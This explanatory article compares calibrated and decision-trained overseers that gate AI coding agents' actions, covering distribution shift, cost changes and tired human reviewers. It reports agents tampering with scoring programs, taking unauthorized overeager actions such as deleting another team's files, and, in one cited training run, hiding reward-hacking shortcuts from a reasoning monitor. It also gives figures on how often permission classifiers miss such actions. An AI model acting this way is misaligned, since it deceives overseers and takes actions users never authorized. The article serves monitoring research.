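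Developers who have labelled actions may not need reinforcement learning. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, point out that when the right answers are known, training directly on a proper scoring rule has the same optimum as a calibration reward, without the noise that reinforcement learning adds. They train a small model this way to route court documents within one organization. They also note that the company behind Jev says it trains for calibrated decisions but hasn't published its method. In an independent comparison they cite, swapping the "yes" and "no" labels between two descriptions changed about half of Jev's answers. A probability that depends so heavily on labels is a poor basis for a gate, even if it was well calibrated with the original wording.

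### No direct comparison in an overseer

No published experiment appears to have trained the same overseer once for accurate probabilities and once for low decision losses, then compared the losses from the two gates. The case for training a language-model overseer either way therefore rests on theory and experiments with other models.

Derner's work on robots comes closest. A language model reads an instruction that may be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and the robot has to execute it, ask a question or refuse. The penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for asking about a clear one. Derner's gate, CATWAY, collects ten separate verdicts from the model, along with graded ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk. A logistic regression turns these into calibrated probabilities, and the gate selects the response with the lowest expected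 penalty.

Derner fitted the gate, CATWAY, on household instructions and compared it with three alternatives: a plain prompt, a prompt that states the costs, and an agent with no gate. On new household instructions, CATWAY's average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives. In two other robot settings, its cost was significantly lower in 9 of 18 comparisons and never significantly higher. These results support calculating the decision from calibrated probabilities over prompting a model to weigh the costs, though CATWAY also used eleven model outputs per decision instead of one. None of the alternatives involved training a model on the cost of its decisions.

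The experiment also shows how calibrated scores can fail when they are too coarse. When the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, these costs require a probability of at least 18/19, or 94.7%, that it is clear before the robot executes it. Suppose the gate uses only the ten verdicts, and 93% of the instructions with ten "clear" verdicts are actually clear. Each of those instructions then gets a calibrated probability of 93%, so the robot never executes anything. For two of the six model configurations that Derner tested, a gate using only the verdicts never executed a clear instruction. On an outside benchmark, that gate had a cost of 0.49 per instruction. CATWAY, whose graded ratings could separate the safer instructions from the rest, had a cost of 0.13 with one configuration and 0.09 with the other.

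## What happens when the agent's actions change

An overseer's calibration and error rates describe how it did on one set of actions. Next month's actions may be different, because the company has switched to another agent, users have found new work for it, or a project has gone live. How much such a distribution shift hurts a calibrated overseer or a decision-trained one depends on what changes:

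- The base rate changes when the agent does harm more or less often, while its harmful actions look the same as before and so do its harmless ones.
- The mix changes when the agent takes more of some kinds of action and fewer of others, and each kind is as risky as before.
- The meaning of an action changes when a command that used to be safe now does damage.

Cai, Jiang and Li (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*, use the standard names "label shift" for a change in the base rate and "covariate shift" for a change in the mix. They point out that if the new data can differ arbitrarily from the old, the old data provide no useful information about the new. Any correction therefore relies on an assumption about what has stayed the same.

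### When harm becomes rarer or more common

Agents differ greatly in how often they misbehave. In December 2026, the AI safety firm Gray Swan published tests of how often agents cheat, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). An agent's behavior also depends on the user's instructions. In an experiment described in the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), removing one explicit statement of what the agent was authorized to do raised Claude Code's rate of overeager behavior from 0.0% to 17.1%. Both tests used scenarios built to reveal such behavior, so the rates in ordinary work are probably much lower, but they could change just as sharply.

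If only the base rate changes, developers can correct calibrated scores without retraining. The odds of harm are p/(1 − p), and the correction is

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

This follows from Bayes' rule. The odds of harm at a given score equal the base-rate odds times the share of harmful actions that get that score divided by the share of harmless actions that do. Under label shift, the ratio of these shares stays the same, so only the base-rate odds need replacing.

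Suppose the base rate in the running example falls tenfold, from 7.5% to 0.75%. The base-rate odds fall from 75/925 to 7.5/992.5, so the correction multiplies all odds by about 0.093.

| Group | Old chance of harm | New chance of harm | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% group | 1% | 0.09% | 0.6 | 637.3 |
| 3% group | 3% | 0.29% | 0.9 | 312.2 |
| 60% group | 60% | 12.3% | 6.0 | 42.9 |

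The gate should now block only the 60% group, for a total cost of about 116. If the cutoff stays at 2%, an overseer that separates all three groups needs the correction to achieve this. With its old scores, the gate would also keep blocking the 3% group, and the cost would be 385. Developers can get the same result as the correction by leaving the scores alone and raising the cutoff to about 18%.

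Model A, which merges the 1% and 3% groups, still leads to the best possible decisions after the base rate falls, also at a cost of 116. Model B, which merges the 3% and 60% groups, does badly. Its corrected score for the merged group is 1.9%, just under the cutoff, so the gate allows everything, at a cost of about 368. Blocking the merged group instead would cost 385. Good decisions now require separating the 3% group from the 60% group, which model B doesn't do because the distinction made no difference at the old base rate.

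With corrected scores, the gate makes the best decisions only with model A at base rates between about 0.1% and 5%, and only with model B between about 5% and 14%. At other base rates, the gate should treat all actions alike, and it does so with either model.

An overseer trained with the hinge loss gives outputs close to 1 or −1, so its developers have no odds to correct. If they know the new base rate, they can still retrain it on the old labelled actions. They would multiply the weight of each harmful example by 0.093, from 49 to about 4.6, and with these weights decision-focused learning would choose model A's grouping. Decision-focused learning can therefore handle a change in the base rate, but it requires a new model, while a calibrated overseer with enough distinct scores needs only one multiplication.

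Both remedies require the new base rate. Averaging the old scores doesn't give it. For an overseer that separates all three groups, the average would fall only to 4.5%, six times the true rate, because the scores still reflect the old base rate. A method that Lipton and colleagues proposed in 2018 avoids this mistake and needs no new labels. In the old data, model A gave its high score to 80% of harmful actions and 4.32% of harmless ones. If it now gives that score to 4.89% of all actions, the base rate must be

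(4.89 − 4.32) / (80 − 4.32) = 0.75%.

The estimate is rough when harm is rare. With 10,000 new actions, the range within two standard errors of the estimate is about 0.2% to 1.3%. The estimate also assumes label shift, so if the agent starts taking harmless actions that look dangerous, the method counts them as a rise in harm.

Label shift is most plausible when the same agent does the same work but, for example, attackers target it less often. It is much less plausible when a company replaces the agent with a different model. If the cheating rate rises from 0.8% to 62.8%, the odds of cheating increase by a factor of about 209, and correcting for that would turn a score of 0.1% into 17%. But two models that differ so much in how often they cheat probably also cheat in different ways, in which case the corrected score is only a guess.

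### When the mix of actions changes

Suppose the 1% and 3% groups swap sizes, so that 300 actions have a 1% chance of harm and 600 have a 3% chance. The 60% group stays the same. An overseer that separates all three groups needs no correction, because each of its scores is still right.

Model A still scores its merged group at 1.67%, but 21 of those 900 actions, or 2.33%, are now harmful. The gate allows all 900, for a total cost of 21 × 49 + 40 = 1,069. Model B's total cost is 3 × 49 + 622 = 769, the lowest possible.

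The base-rate correction doesn't help model A, because the overall base rate has risen only from 7.5% to 8.1%. Correcting for that would move the merged score to 1.8%, still below the cutoff. Recalibrating on newly labelled actions would give the right score of 2.33%, and the gate would then block everything, at a cost of 919. That is an improvement, but still 150 more than model B's cost.

Model B's scores are now wrong too, since it scores its merged group at 17.25% and the true rate is 11.1%. This error doesn't change what the gate blocks, and no other change in the sizes of the three groups would either. Model B merges only actions that the gate should block, so their average chance of harm is at least 3% in any proportions. Model A merges actions from both sides of the cutoff, so whether the gate blocks them depends on how common each kind is.

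So the two models fail under different shifts. Training for accuracy can leave an overseer with groups that straddle the cutoff, and a change in the mix can then make its decisions worse. Training for decisions at one cutoff removes distinctions elsewhere, and a change in the base rate may make those distinctions necessary. (A change in costs has a similar effect, because it also moves the cutoff.)

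Model B withstands changes in the mix of actions partly because the example is simple enough that it makes the right decision for every group. A real overseer makes some wrong decisions, and decision-focused learning puts them where they add least to the loss on the training data, which can mean among rare actions. Suppose an overseer wrongly allows a kind of action with a 3% chance of harm. If 10 of every 1,000 actions are of this kind, the error adds 5 to the total loss. If the agent's work changes and 300 of every 1,000 are, the same error adds 150.

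Developers can also correct for a change in the mix by reweighting their old labelled actions. In this example, each action from the 1% group would count half and each action from the 3% group would count twice, which gives model A's merged group the correct rate of 2.33% without any new labels. But to find these weights, developers need a second model that can tell the two groups apart. This may be practical even if the second model is too slow to run before every command, as long as it can analyze a log overnight.

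Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the error from reweighting in a related task, setting ranges that should contain the true costs a chosen share of the time. If the weights are exactly right, the actual share differs from the target by at most the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, divided by n + 1, where n is the number of labelled cases used to set the ranges. With 1,000 cases and weights from 0.5 to 2, the bound is 0.4 percentage points. If the largest weight is instead 1,000 times the smallest, the bound is close to 100 points, which is too loose to be useful. Setting a cutoff from a limit on harm has the same problem, because its guarantee also assumes that new actions resemble the labelled ones.

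Experiments with trained models show the same weakness in calibrated scores. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of estimating uncertainty on images, text and advertising data. Calibration generally got worse as the test data moved further from the training data, and temperature scaling, which worked well on familiar data, helped much less. Averaging several separately trained networks worked best under these shifts. In more recent tests by Kivimäki and colleagues, calibration also collapsed on the tutoring data. None of these experiments tested a language-model overseer, but the results are a good reason to recheck an overseer's calibration after any large change in its work.

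### When the same action becomes harmful

In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse to save time. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The deletion would have been harmless if nobody else had needed the file, but an overseer that sees only the command can't tell the two cases apart. If teams begin sharing a cache that used to be private, the overseer's old risk scores for deletions become too low.

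Suppose this happens to the whole 1% group, so its actions now have a 5% chance of harm. The gate should block everything, at a cost of 901. An overseer with the three original scores still allows the group, as does model B, and each has a cost of 1,801. Model A has a cost of 1,951. Neither way of training helps, because both models learned from outcomes from before the change.

Unlabelled data don't reveal the change either, because the agent proposes the same commands in the same proportions and the scores look the same as before. Developers have to find out what happened after some of the allowed actions. If they check 100 actions from this group and raise an alarm when four or more turn out harmful, they will detect the change about 74% of the time. If nothing has changed, they will raise a false alarm about 2% of the time.

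### Auto mode on ambiguous tasks

The error rates that Anthropic published for auto mode, including a 17% miss rate for overeager actions, came mainly from its own users' work. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode's permission gate on harder cases. They wrote 128 requests for routine work on software systems, making the user's aim clear but leaving the limits of the task unclear. A user might ask for a cleanup without making clear which branches or files the agent could delete.

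The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorized (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). This was partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files within the project, which auto mode allows without checking. When the usual command-line tool was missing, the agent often edited the system's files directly to get the same result.

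Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the underlying counts, which make it possible to separate the two causes.

| | Unauthorized, missed | Unauthorized, blocked | Authorized, blocked | Authorized, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 64 | 27 | 22 | 47 |
| File edits, not checked | 51 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| All actions | 115 | 27 | 22 | 89 |

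The classifier never scored the file edits, so better scores couldn't have prevented the 51 misses among them. Even among the actions it did check, it missed 64 of 91 unauthorized ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 authorized ones (31.9%). At the error rates Anthropic reported, it would have missed about 15 and wrongly blocked less than one on average.

The gap arose because the classifier was worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones in this set. Under label shift, where only the base rate changes, both error rates would have stayed the same, because the miss rate is measured only on harmful actions and the false-alarm rate only on harmless ones. A stricter or looser cutoff would have raised one rate and lowered the other. A developer who corrected Anthropic's figures for the base rate alone would therefore have badly underestimated the misses.

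Ji and colleagues don't think the two results contradict each other, because the workloads were different. In the test, according to Machine Heart, auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorized actions when the request concerned a single target and 77.6% when it covered the widest range of targets. It blocked 34.8% of authorized actions in high-risk settings and 9.2% in low-risk ones. The classifier therefore seems to respond more to signs of danger than to whether the user gave permission.

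The test used only four kinds of task, and a language model labelled the actions. Humans verified the labels, but on deliberately ambiguous tasks some are still open to dispute. Even so, the test shows that a miss rate depends on both the overseer and the set of actions. A later evaluation of permission prompts, which the programmer Simon Willison describes, swapped one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. We can infer little about ambiguous commands from results on clearly dangerous ones, however many people take part.

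### Finding the shifts that matter

Developers often watch for distribution shift by testing whether new data look different from old data. These tests can flag changes that don't affect the best decision. In Liu's example of two routes, suppose that the variable route's cost rises by 5 wherever x is below 1. This is a large shift by standard statistical measures, but the traveller already avoids that route when x is below 1, so the best choices stay the same. Likewise, a gate doesn't need to change if the 60% group becomes 90% harmful.

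A stress test based on accuracy can also direct attention to the wrong kinds of action. The table shows how much each kind of action adds, on average, to model A's Brier score and to the loss from its gate.

| Group | Brier score per action | Cost per action |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.49 |
| 3% | 0.029 | 1.47 |
| 60% | 0.240 | 0.40 |

Suppose a tester may replace 300 of the 1% actions with actions from another group. Adding 60% actions would worsen the Brier score most, raising the total from 39 to 108. However, the total decision loss would fall from 775 to 748, because the average loss from blocking a 60% action is 0.40, slightly less than the 0.49 from allowing a 1% action. Adding 3% actions instead would raise the Brier score only to 45 but increase the decision loss to 1,069.

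Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, found this mismatch in real data. They trained models on US census records to predict who was unemployed or had a low income, then used the predictions to allocate limited help. For each model, they searched among shifts of limited size for the one that did the most damage by a given measure, such as accuracy or decision quality. For one set of models trained on log loss to predict income, the worst shift for accuracy caused, on average, only 14% as much loss in decision quality as the worst shift for decisions. A developer who relied on the accuracy test would have greatly overestimated how robust the system's decisions were.

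The study also included models trained on the SPO loss, and which shifts were worst again depended on the measure. There is little other evidence on decision-focused models under changed inputs, but the study doesn't settle which training method works better under those changes. The published comparison scales each model's losses by that model's own worst case, so it shows whether an accuracy test finds the harmful shifts, not which model loses more under them. The decisions also differ from a gate's, because giving limited help to one person means withholding it from another, whereas a gate can decide on each action separately.

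Tracking the cost of decisions instead can also be misleading. When the base rate falls tenfold, the cost of an accurate overseer with uncorrected scores falls from 625 to 385. The gate appears to have improved, but the best possible cost is now 116. When the 1% and 3% groups swap sizes, model B's cost rises from 625 to 769, even though its decisions are still the best possible. In both cases, developers need to know how much lower the cost would have been with the best possible decisions.

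*Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) proposes a test for this called RADAR. It first uses the existing decision to infer how its makers weighed different outcomes, much as a 2% cutoff implies that a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. It then uses half of the new data to find the best decision for current conditions, and the other half to measure how much worse the existing decision is. It raises an alarm only if the gap is significantly larger than a chosen tolerance.

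In one experiment, a shop divided its shelf space among clothing, footwear and accessories, and pictures of products represented customer demand. Zheng and colleagues either changed the pictures without changing the demand for each category, or changed the demand so that the shop needed to divide its space differently. The table shows how often each of three tests raised an alarm in 50 trials.

| Shift | Any change in the data | Change in cost | RADAR |
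|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, small | 90% | 4% | 4% |
| Harmless, large | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Harmful, medium | 28% | 10% | 38% |
| Harmful, large | 66% | 4% | 68% |

RADAR detected the large harmful shift about as often as the general test did, so its main advantage was ignoring the harmless ones. The cost test did badly partly because the researchers deliberately chose a harmful shift that barely affected the cost of the existing decision. RADAR still missed about a third of the large harmful shifts, and Zheng and colleagues warn that the absence of an alarm doesn't prove a decision is still good.

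RADAR was also applied to police districts in Atlanta, where the city introduced a districting plan in December 2011 and replaced it in March 2019. A general test for change raised an alarm at every check, while RADAR raised its first in June 2016. The new plan reduced the imbalance in workload by 43%, which supports the view that the old one had become inadequate. However, one city isn't enough to establish how reliable the June 2016 date is.

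A test like this would need recent actions with known outcomes to work for a gate. RADAR assumes that developers can calculate the loss from every possible decision using the new data, but the loss from allowing a command depends on whether that command would have done harm.

### Updating the overseer continuously

Developers can also keep training the overseer as new actions arrive. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) studies this for decision-focused models. In each round, the model receives the current conditions, predicts the loss from each option and chooses one. It then receives the true losses and updates before the next round. Both the conditions and the losses can change over time.

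Decision loss is flat almost everywhere, so Capitaine and colleagues replace the abrupt choice with a smooth approximation when calculating each update. The approximation uses a penalty that keeps decisions slightly away from the extremes. For a gate, this would be like treating an action as 90% allowed instead of fully allowed, so a small change in the score has some effect.

Each of the two algorithms has a proven limit on a different kind of regret. Static regret compares the learner with the best single model for the whole period, and dynamic regret compares it with the best model for each round. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions at the original base rate and then 1,000 at a tenth of that rate. The best fixed policy blocks only the 60% group, for a total loss of 775 + 116 = 891. Changing policy at the right moment would reduce the loss to 625 + 116 = 741. A learner with a loss of 891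 therefore has no static regret but a dynamic regret of 150. If the agent's actions are likely to change, low dynamic regret is the more useful guarantee.

In simulations of a knapsack problem, where the learner picks the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit, these algorithms did better than online versions of both prediction-focused training and the SPO approach, whether or not the environment changed. This result supports decision-focused learning under changing inputs more directly than Ren and colleagues' results do, but only for settings where the true values the learner had to predict are revealed after every round. A gate usually gets no feedback on whether an action it blocked would have been harmful, and some harm takes weeks to appear.

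### When the agent adapts to the signal

Oversight itself can also change an agent's actions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. During training, words associated with reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a reward without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of such shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

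If the 26% rise applies to the same shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though this was one small run.

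Suppose an overseer judges solutions by whether the reasoning mentions a shortcut. At the start of training, 10% of solutions take shortcuts, and honest solutions never mention any. Among solutions that mention no shortcut, 1.2% take one at the start of training and 5.0% do at the end. A gate with a 2% cutoff should therefore allow these solutions at first and block them later, but the overseer's score for them would stay at 1.2%. Correcting for the higher base rate of shortcuts would raise the score only to 1.6%, because the penalty applied in training also made the agent mention a smaller share of its shortcuts.

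A decision-trained overseer that relied on the same words would make the same mistake. A gate that only blocks actions doesn't retrain the agent, but if developers use the gate's verdicts as a reward in training, the agent may learn to avoid whatever the overseer detects. Fewer alarms could then mean either less harm or harm that is harder to see. To tell these apart, developers need to label a sample of the actions that the overseer scored as safe.

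## What happens when costs, responses or reviewers change

The best response to an agent's proposed actions can change even when the actions and their chances of harm stay the same. For example, a company may start backing up its files every hour, so that a mistaken deletion does less damage. It may also hire someone to review doubtful commands, and that reviewer may get tired.

If the backups lower the cost of a miss in the running example from 49 to 9, the cutoff rises from 2% to 10%. The gate should then start allowing the 3% group.

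| Overseer | Total cost when a miss costs 49 | When a miss costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (merges 1% and 3%) | 775 | 175 |
| Model B (merges 3% and 60%) | 625 | 385 |
| Three separate scores | 625 | 175 |

Model A now leads to the best possible decisions. The gate allows all 900 merged actions and blocks the 60% group, at a cost of 15 × 9 + 40 = 175. Model B's merged group still scores 17.25%, which is above the new cutoff, so the gate still blocks all 400 actions in it, at a total cost of 6 × 9 + 331 = 385.

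Choosing another cutoff for model B doesn't help, because the gate now has to allow the 3% group and block the 60% group, but model B gives both the same score. Allowing both would cost 69 × 9 = 621, compared with 331 for blocking both.

Model A would do badly if the cost of a miss rose from 9 to 49 times that of a false alarm. But it is the right choice over a proportionally wider range, from about 0.7 to 32 times, while model B is right from about 32 to 99 times. An overseer with three separate scores is right across both ranges, and its operators only have to calculate a new cutoff when the costs change.

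A new response can have the same effect as a new cost. Suppose a miss costs 49 again, and the company hires a reviewer who catches 70% of harmful actions, never rejects a harmless one, and costs 0.4 per review. With three separate scores, the gate should send only the 3% group to the reviewer, which lowers the total from 625 to 586. With model B, it would have to send the 60% group too, and the harm the reviewer missed would cost more than blocking everything in the merged group. The gate therefore never uses the reviewer, and the total stays at 625.

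### Tests with changed constraints

Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, tested what happens when the predictions concern the same quantities but the permitted decisions change. They were mainly proposing a new training method, PEAR, which takes the ordinary prediction error and removes the part that can't affect the decision. For example, if an investor divides a fixed sum among shares, overestimating every return by the same amount doesn't change the best division, so PEAR doesn't correct that error. (In the route and knapsack problems below, it keeps a small part of such errors so that training doesn't stall.)

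The experiments compared PEAR with two-stage training on squared error and with four other decision-focused methods: SPO+, perturbed decisions, DBB (which interpolates between decisions to get a gradient) and LAVA (which compares the best decision with neighbouring ones). Every method trained a linear model, but the true costs followed an eighth-degree polynomial, so the models were badly misspecified.

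In the route problem, the models trained on journeys between two opposite corners of a 5 × 5 grid and were tested on journeys between the other two corners. In the knapsack problem, the models chose from 100 items. The weight limit was half of the items' total weight in training and between 30% and 90% of it in the tests. The table gives regret as a percentage of the best possible result, averaged over five runs.

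| Training method | Routes, as trained | Routes, other corners | Knapsack, 50% limit (as trained) | 30% limit | 90% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 15.4 | 14.0 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| SPO+ | 4.4 | 43.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Perturbed decisions | 5.2 | 32.3 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| DBB | 14.8 | 31.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| LAVA | 6.2 | 123.4 | 1.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| PEAR | 4.2 | 21.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

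SPO+ had less than a third of the regret of two-stage training on the original routes, but about three times as much on the new ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that most decision-focused methods memorize the best paths instead of learning the cost of each road. Their results fit this explanation, because the six methods rank in almost the same order by prediction error as by regret on the new routes. The only two that change places are nearly tied.

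The knapsack problem is closer to a gate, because a good packer ranks the items by value per unit of weight and the limit, like a cutoff, determines how far down the list to go. Decision-focused learning often kept its advantage in this problem. PEAR had the lowest regret at every limit, and SPO+ still did better than two-stage training at the 30% limit, though slightly worse at 90%. This suggests that a ranking learned for one cutoff can still be useful at another. However, the advantage partly reflects how badly the linear model fits. When the true costs followed a second-degree polynomial, two-stage training and PEAR both had a regret of 0.14% at the 90% limit, compared with 0.44% for SPO+ and 5.1% for perturbed decisions.

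In a third test, Lee and colleagues trained models to choose portfolios for investors who can only buy shares, then allowed short selling (betting that a share will fall). Before the change, the decision-focused methods had slightly lower regret than two-stage training (85% to 88%, compared with 91%). With short positions of up to 10% of the portfolio in each share, two-stage training had the lowest regret, at 120%, followed by PEAR at 124% and two other decision-focused methods at 129% and 130%. With regret this high, none of the methods produced good portfolios.

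These experiments support the concern about model B, but also show that the damage depends on the problem and the training method. None of them changed how bad one kind of error is compared with another, which is the change that matters most for a gate.

### Preparing an overseer for several costs

Supporters of decision-focused learning can train the overseer over a range of costs, give it the costs as an input, or retrain it when the costs change.

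In *Multi-Task Predict-then-Optimize*, Tang and Khalil (2022) trained one model on the combined decision losses of several problems, such as different journeys on the same road network. They found that this gave good trade-offs between the problems, particularly with many problems and little data. Developers have to specify each problem and its weight before training. Suppose they train a two-score overseer with equal weight on miss costs of 49 and 9. Model A's total loss is 775 + 175 = 950 and model B's is 625 + 385 = 1,010, so training would favor model A, although the company with the higher miss cost would have a loss 150 lower with model B. Training favors model B only if that company gets more than about 58% of the weight. Training on more miss costs brings the training loss closer to a proper scoring rule, which averages over all cutoffs.

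Giving the overseer the costs as an input might avoid the compromise. *Training Over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability* (2024) aims to train one model that approximates the best performance of several specialized ones. Such an overseer could group actions as model A does when a miss costs 9 and as model B does when a miss costs 49.

In *Optimizing for ROC Curves on Class-Imbalanced Data*, Lieberman, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this on image classifiers. For each training batch, they drew a new setting for the loss and fed it to the network, where small added layers used it to rescale the internal activations. This added about 8,300 parameters, and on the smaller images they trained for 500 passes through the data instead of the usual 200. The average AUROC rose on all 45 pairs of image classes they tried, by a mean of 0.010.

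But once Lieberman and colleagues had trained a network, its ROC curve, which shows the trade-off between misses and false alarms at every cutoff, was almost identical whichever setting they passed in. The setting changed the scores but barely changed their ranking, so moving the cutoff would have had much the same effect. They mostly varied a setting that shifts the scores, not the cost of an error, so their result doesn't rule out an overseer that regroups actions when costs change. Such an overseer would need more capacity than model A or B, though, because anyone who ran it once with each cost could tell all three groups apart.

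Retraining is the simplest of these options. It needs no new labels, because the chances of harm haven't changed, but the developers must have kept the old labelled actions and must test the new gate before using it. The delay may be acceptable after a yearly review of costs, but not after an incident, when a security team may want a stricter gate within minutes. The online algorithms of Capitaine and colleagues can handle changing objectives, but they adapt using losses observed after the change. A company that changes its own costs knows about the change beforehand and can adjust a calibrated gate immediately.

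### Reviewers who get tired

The rule for escalating an action, p > C_escalate / C_miss, assumes that the reviewer catches all harm. If the reviewer catches only a share r of it, escalating costs C_escalate + p × (1 − r) × C_miss. The gate should then ask the reviewer instead of allowing the action when

p > C_escalate / (r × C_miss).

With an escalation cost of 1 and a harm cost of 50, the cutoff is 2% for a perfect reviewer, 4% for one who catches half the harm, and 20% for one who catches a tenth.

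The gate affects r, because a reviewer who checks more actions has less attention for each. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of harm when checking 300 actions and 60% when checking 900. Each review costs 0.4 and a miss costs 49. The table compares three policies for an overseer that separates all three groups. The gate always blocks the 60% group. For any other group it doesn't send to the reviewer, it chooses the option with the lowest cost.

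| Sent to the reviewer | Harm caught in review | Total cost expected at 95% | Actual total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 625 | 625 |
| 3% group (300 actions) | 95% | 476 | 476 |
| 1% and 3% groups (900 actions) | 60% | 437 | 694 |

An operator who assumed that the reviewer would always catch 95% of harmful actions would send all 900 actions for review, expecting a cost of 437. The actual cost would be 694, more than with no reviewer. With the 600 extra reviews, the reviewer catches only about 0.5 more harmful actions on average, because most of the gain from catching harmful actions in the 1% group is offset by additional misses in the 3% group.

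Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a tiring reviewer for a coding agent. The test set contained 125 hand-labelled actions, most of them deliberately difficult. Turan counted 83 of them as dangerous, meaning that they needed approval or should never run. A language model scored the actions that simple rules couldn't settle. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%.

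| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | If the gate escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this simulation, asking about everything is less safe than asking about roughly two thirds of the actions. But Turan assumed the fatigue formula rather than measuring it in people, so the result only shows what would follow if reviewers tired this way. The rates of 64% to 72% also come from a test set in which two thirds of the actions are dangerous. If nearly all actions are harmless, as in ordinary coding work, the best rate is probably much lower.

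### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor swapped one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The classifier allowed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of those, so having the testers review what the classifier allowed would have prevented very little harm.

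Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose from a bad command, so they may have read the prompts less carefully than they would have at work. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through quickly, so fatigue may explain only part of the decline. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the testers or the classifier would have stopped.

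Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in real work and concludes that many approve them by reflex. The rate is weak evidence of this, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all prompts if nearly all were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This may mean they pay more attention to some kinds of question than to others, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

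If the testers' detection rates applied to a gate with an escalation cost of 1 and a harm cost of 50, the cutoff for asking a person would rise from about 12% early in a session to 40% after 50 prompts. A gate that can also block should usually block instead of asking. With a review cost of 0.4 and a miss cost of 49, asking about the 3% group is better than blocking it only if the reviewer catches at least 61% of the harm.

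Tired reviewers don't always become more permissive. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The radiologists raised more false alarms as the morning went on, whereas Anthropic's testers approved more dangerous commands.

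### Adjusting the gate to the reviewer

A fixed cutoff can therefore be wrong even if the overseer's scores are perfectly calibrated. Decision-focused learning with a fixed cost of escalation has the same problem, and correcting it may require retraining.

With calibrated scores, operators can recalculate the cutoff from an estimate of how much harm the reviewer catches at each workload. For each possible cutoff, they count the actions the gate would send for review and look up the reviewer's detection rate at that workload. They then choose the cutoff with the lowest total expected cost of reviews, misses and false alarms, as in the table with 300 and 900 reviews. Updating the cutoff before each action to match the reviewer's current fatigue isn't quite enough, because each review also makes the reviewer less reliable on later actions.

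Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a system along these lines for reviewing possible bank fraud. One model estimates the chance of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge the case correctly. A separate program assigns cases within each analyst's capacity. Operators can change these capacities without retraining either model. In simulations with nine artificial analysts, the system reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods.

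Alves and colleagues argue that joint training is fragile because the model learns least about the cases it would normally hand to an analyst. If an analyst is away, the model has to decide those cases itself. But their own system adapts less easily to changes in cost than to changes in capacity, because they weight the training examples by cost. It also limits how many cases each analyst gets, but doesn't account for analysts becoming less accurate before they reach that limit.

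Decision-focused learning can include fatigue in the training loss. If the gate has already sent n actions to the reviewer, sending another harmful one costs

C_escalate + (1 − r(n)) × C_miss,

where r(n) is the reviewer's chance of catching it. Developers then minimize the total over a whole session, so that the loss includes the effect of each review on later ones.

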